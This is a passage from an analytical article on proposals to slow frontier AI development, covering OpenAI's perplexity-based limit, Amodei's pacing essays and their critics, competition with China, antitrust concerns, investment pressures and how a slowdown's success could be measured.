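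A perplexity score also depends on how a company divides text into fragments. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −log(*p*) add up to 20 for each. If one company divides the passage into 25 fragments and the other uses 20 larger ones, the first model scores 0.80 and the second scores 1.00. The score also varies with the test text, and OpenAI measured its models on a private collection of company code. A company close to an agreed limit would have a reason to choose the method that made its model look worse.

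Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming out almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit on perplexity alone would not have restricted any of those gains. Mint's *Explained* lists this among four weaknesses that Pachocki himself named.

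Perplexity still has one clear advantage over computing power as a measure. Researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips, and perplexity reflects many of those gains, while a limit on chips would miss them. It would probably work best as one of several warning signs. Pachocki has not yet proposed an initial limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from other laboratories. OpenAI also does not say who would punish a company that broke the limit, whereas Amodei wants Congress to give regulators that power.

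### Promises and motives

Critics have good reason to ask how long these attempts will last. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if safety required it. On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American research and campaign group, cited that decision, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and that some signers strongly favoured faster AI. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

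Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer habits. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but answers that a company which leads in order to set an example also makes everyone else speed up. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than either man, and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei calls even a pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

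Other critics think the proposals go too far, and suspect a commercial motive. The September essay came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the second followed 11 days after the sale raised about $81 billion. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making the case for stopping open models and concentrating power in Anthropic. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that large firms can afford to obey rules that would put a newcomer out of business. It also notes that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears that now look exaggerated.

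A law that covers only frontier companies would spare most newcomers, but not one that was about to catch up. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI in public. But Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress that the public saw only when somebody leaked it in October. Still, a company can profit from a good rule, as DuPont could from the limits on CFCs, so it makes more sense to judge the rules by whether they would constrain Anthropic when it wanted to go faster.

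### Rivals and money

The case for slowing down unilaterally is weakest when rivals are close behind. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, so a six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of it. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), he would slow down only as far as that lead allows. But he also wants an extra year or two for safety research. American companies can't delay that long on their own without falling behind, so his plan needs either a longer lead or an agreement with China.

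To protect the American lead, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop companies there from training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic says that people linked to Alibaba collected such answers in 151 million exchanges. If Chinese developers depend on copying, slower American development would also give them less to copy, and the lead might shrink by less than the length of the slowdown. But export controls make an agreement harder to reach. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, Alberto reports. Models with published weights are another difficulty, because an agreement between the large companies would not bind people who already have copies.

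American companies may not be free to agree on a pace among themselves. Competition law forbids some agreements to limit output whatever their purpose, and Lawfare warns that a detailed pause agreed between rivals might be one of them. Amodei therefore wants the government's help. Altman, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, says that companies need not wait for an exemption before they begin. They can certainly publish their safety tests without one, but agreeing on when each of them will next train a model is legally riskier. A law that set the limit for every company would avoid that risk.

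By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. Some of it is for unrelated things, but most is for data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years. A company owes rent on its leases whether it uses its chips to train a new model, uses them to answer customers' questions or leaves them idle.

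AI companies can still slow down after investing in data centres, because the same chips can often serve existing models or run safety experiments. This makes a data centre more flexible than the Navy's reactor, which was good for only one design. But lenders and shareholders provided the money in expectation of rapid growth, and a company that has promised such growth will find reasons to resume training. Quartz reports that in January Amodei himself called the trillions of dollars at stake a trap. The biologists who paused some experiments before Asilomar did not face this financial pressure. In 2023 the companies could have slowed down at a far lower cost, but they had much less evidence that they should, which closely matches the Collingridge dilemma.

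### How to tell whether the path has changed

A pause by one company can have little effect on when a new AI capability first appears. Suppose three companies would reach a new capability level on 1 March, 1 April and 1 May. If only the first company pauses, whether for six weeks or a year, the capability appears on 1 April, one month late. Any further delay would require other companies to pause too.

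The pace of progress is therefore best measured by comparing the best model available from any company with the earlier trend. Researchers could use test results up to August 2026 to record a forecast now, then check it in a year. OpenAI's published scores would help if other companies released theirs. Without such a forecast, it may never be clear whether Amodei's plan worked, because he says that progress "will still seem fast" even if it does, and progress will certainly seem fast if the plan fails.

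Pacing is also meant to let safety catch up, so slower progress alone would not be enough. A useful sign would be if more capable models, given the same kind of work, less often did things their users would strongly object to.

By early December there was no sign that frontier development had slowed. Google was still releasing models quickly, and OpenAI's pace had been increasing. Three months is too short to prove that the effort has failed, particularly as Anthropic's postponed model would not have been finished by then. Stronger evidence of success would be a company holding back from a training run it wanted and could afford because an outside evaluator objected or a shared limit ruled it out, while its main rivals accepted the same limit. Nobody has yet reported such a case.
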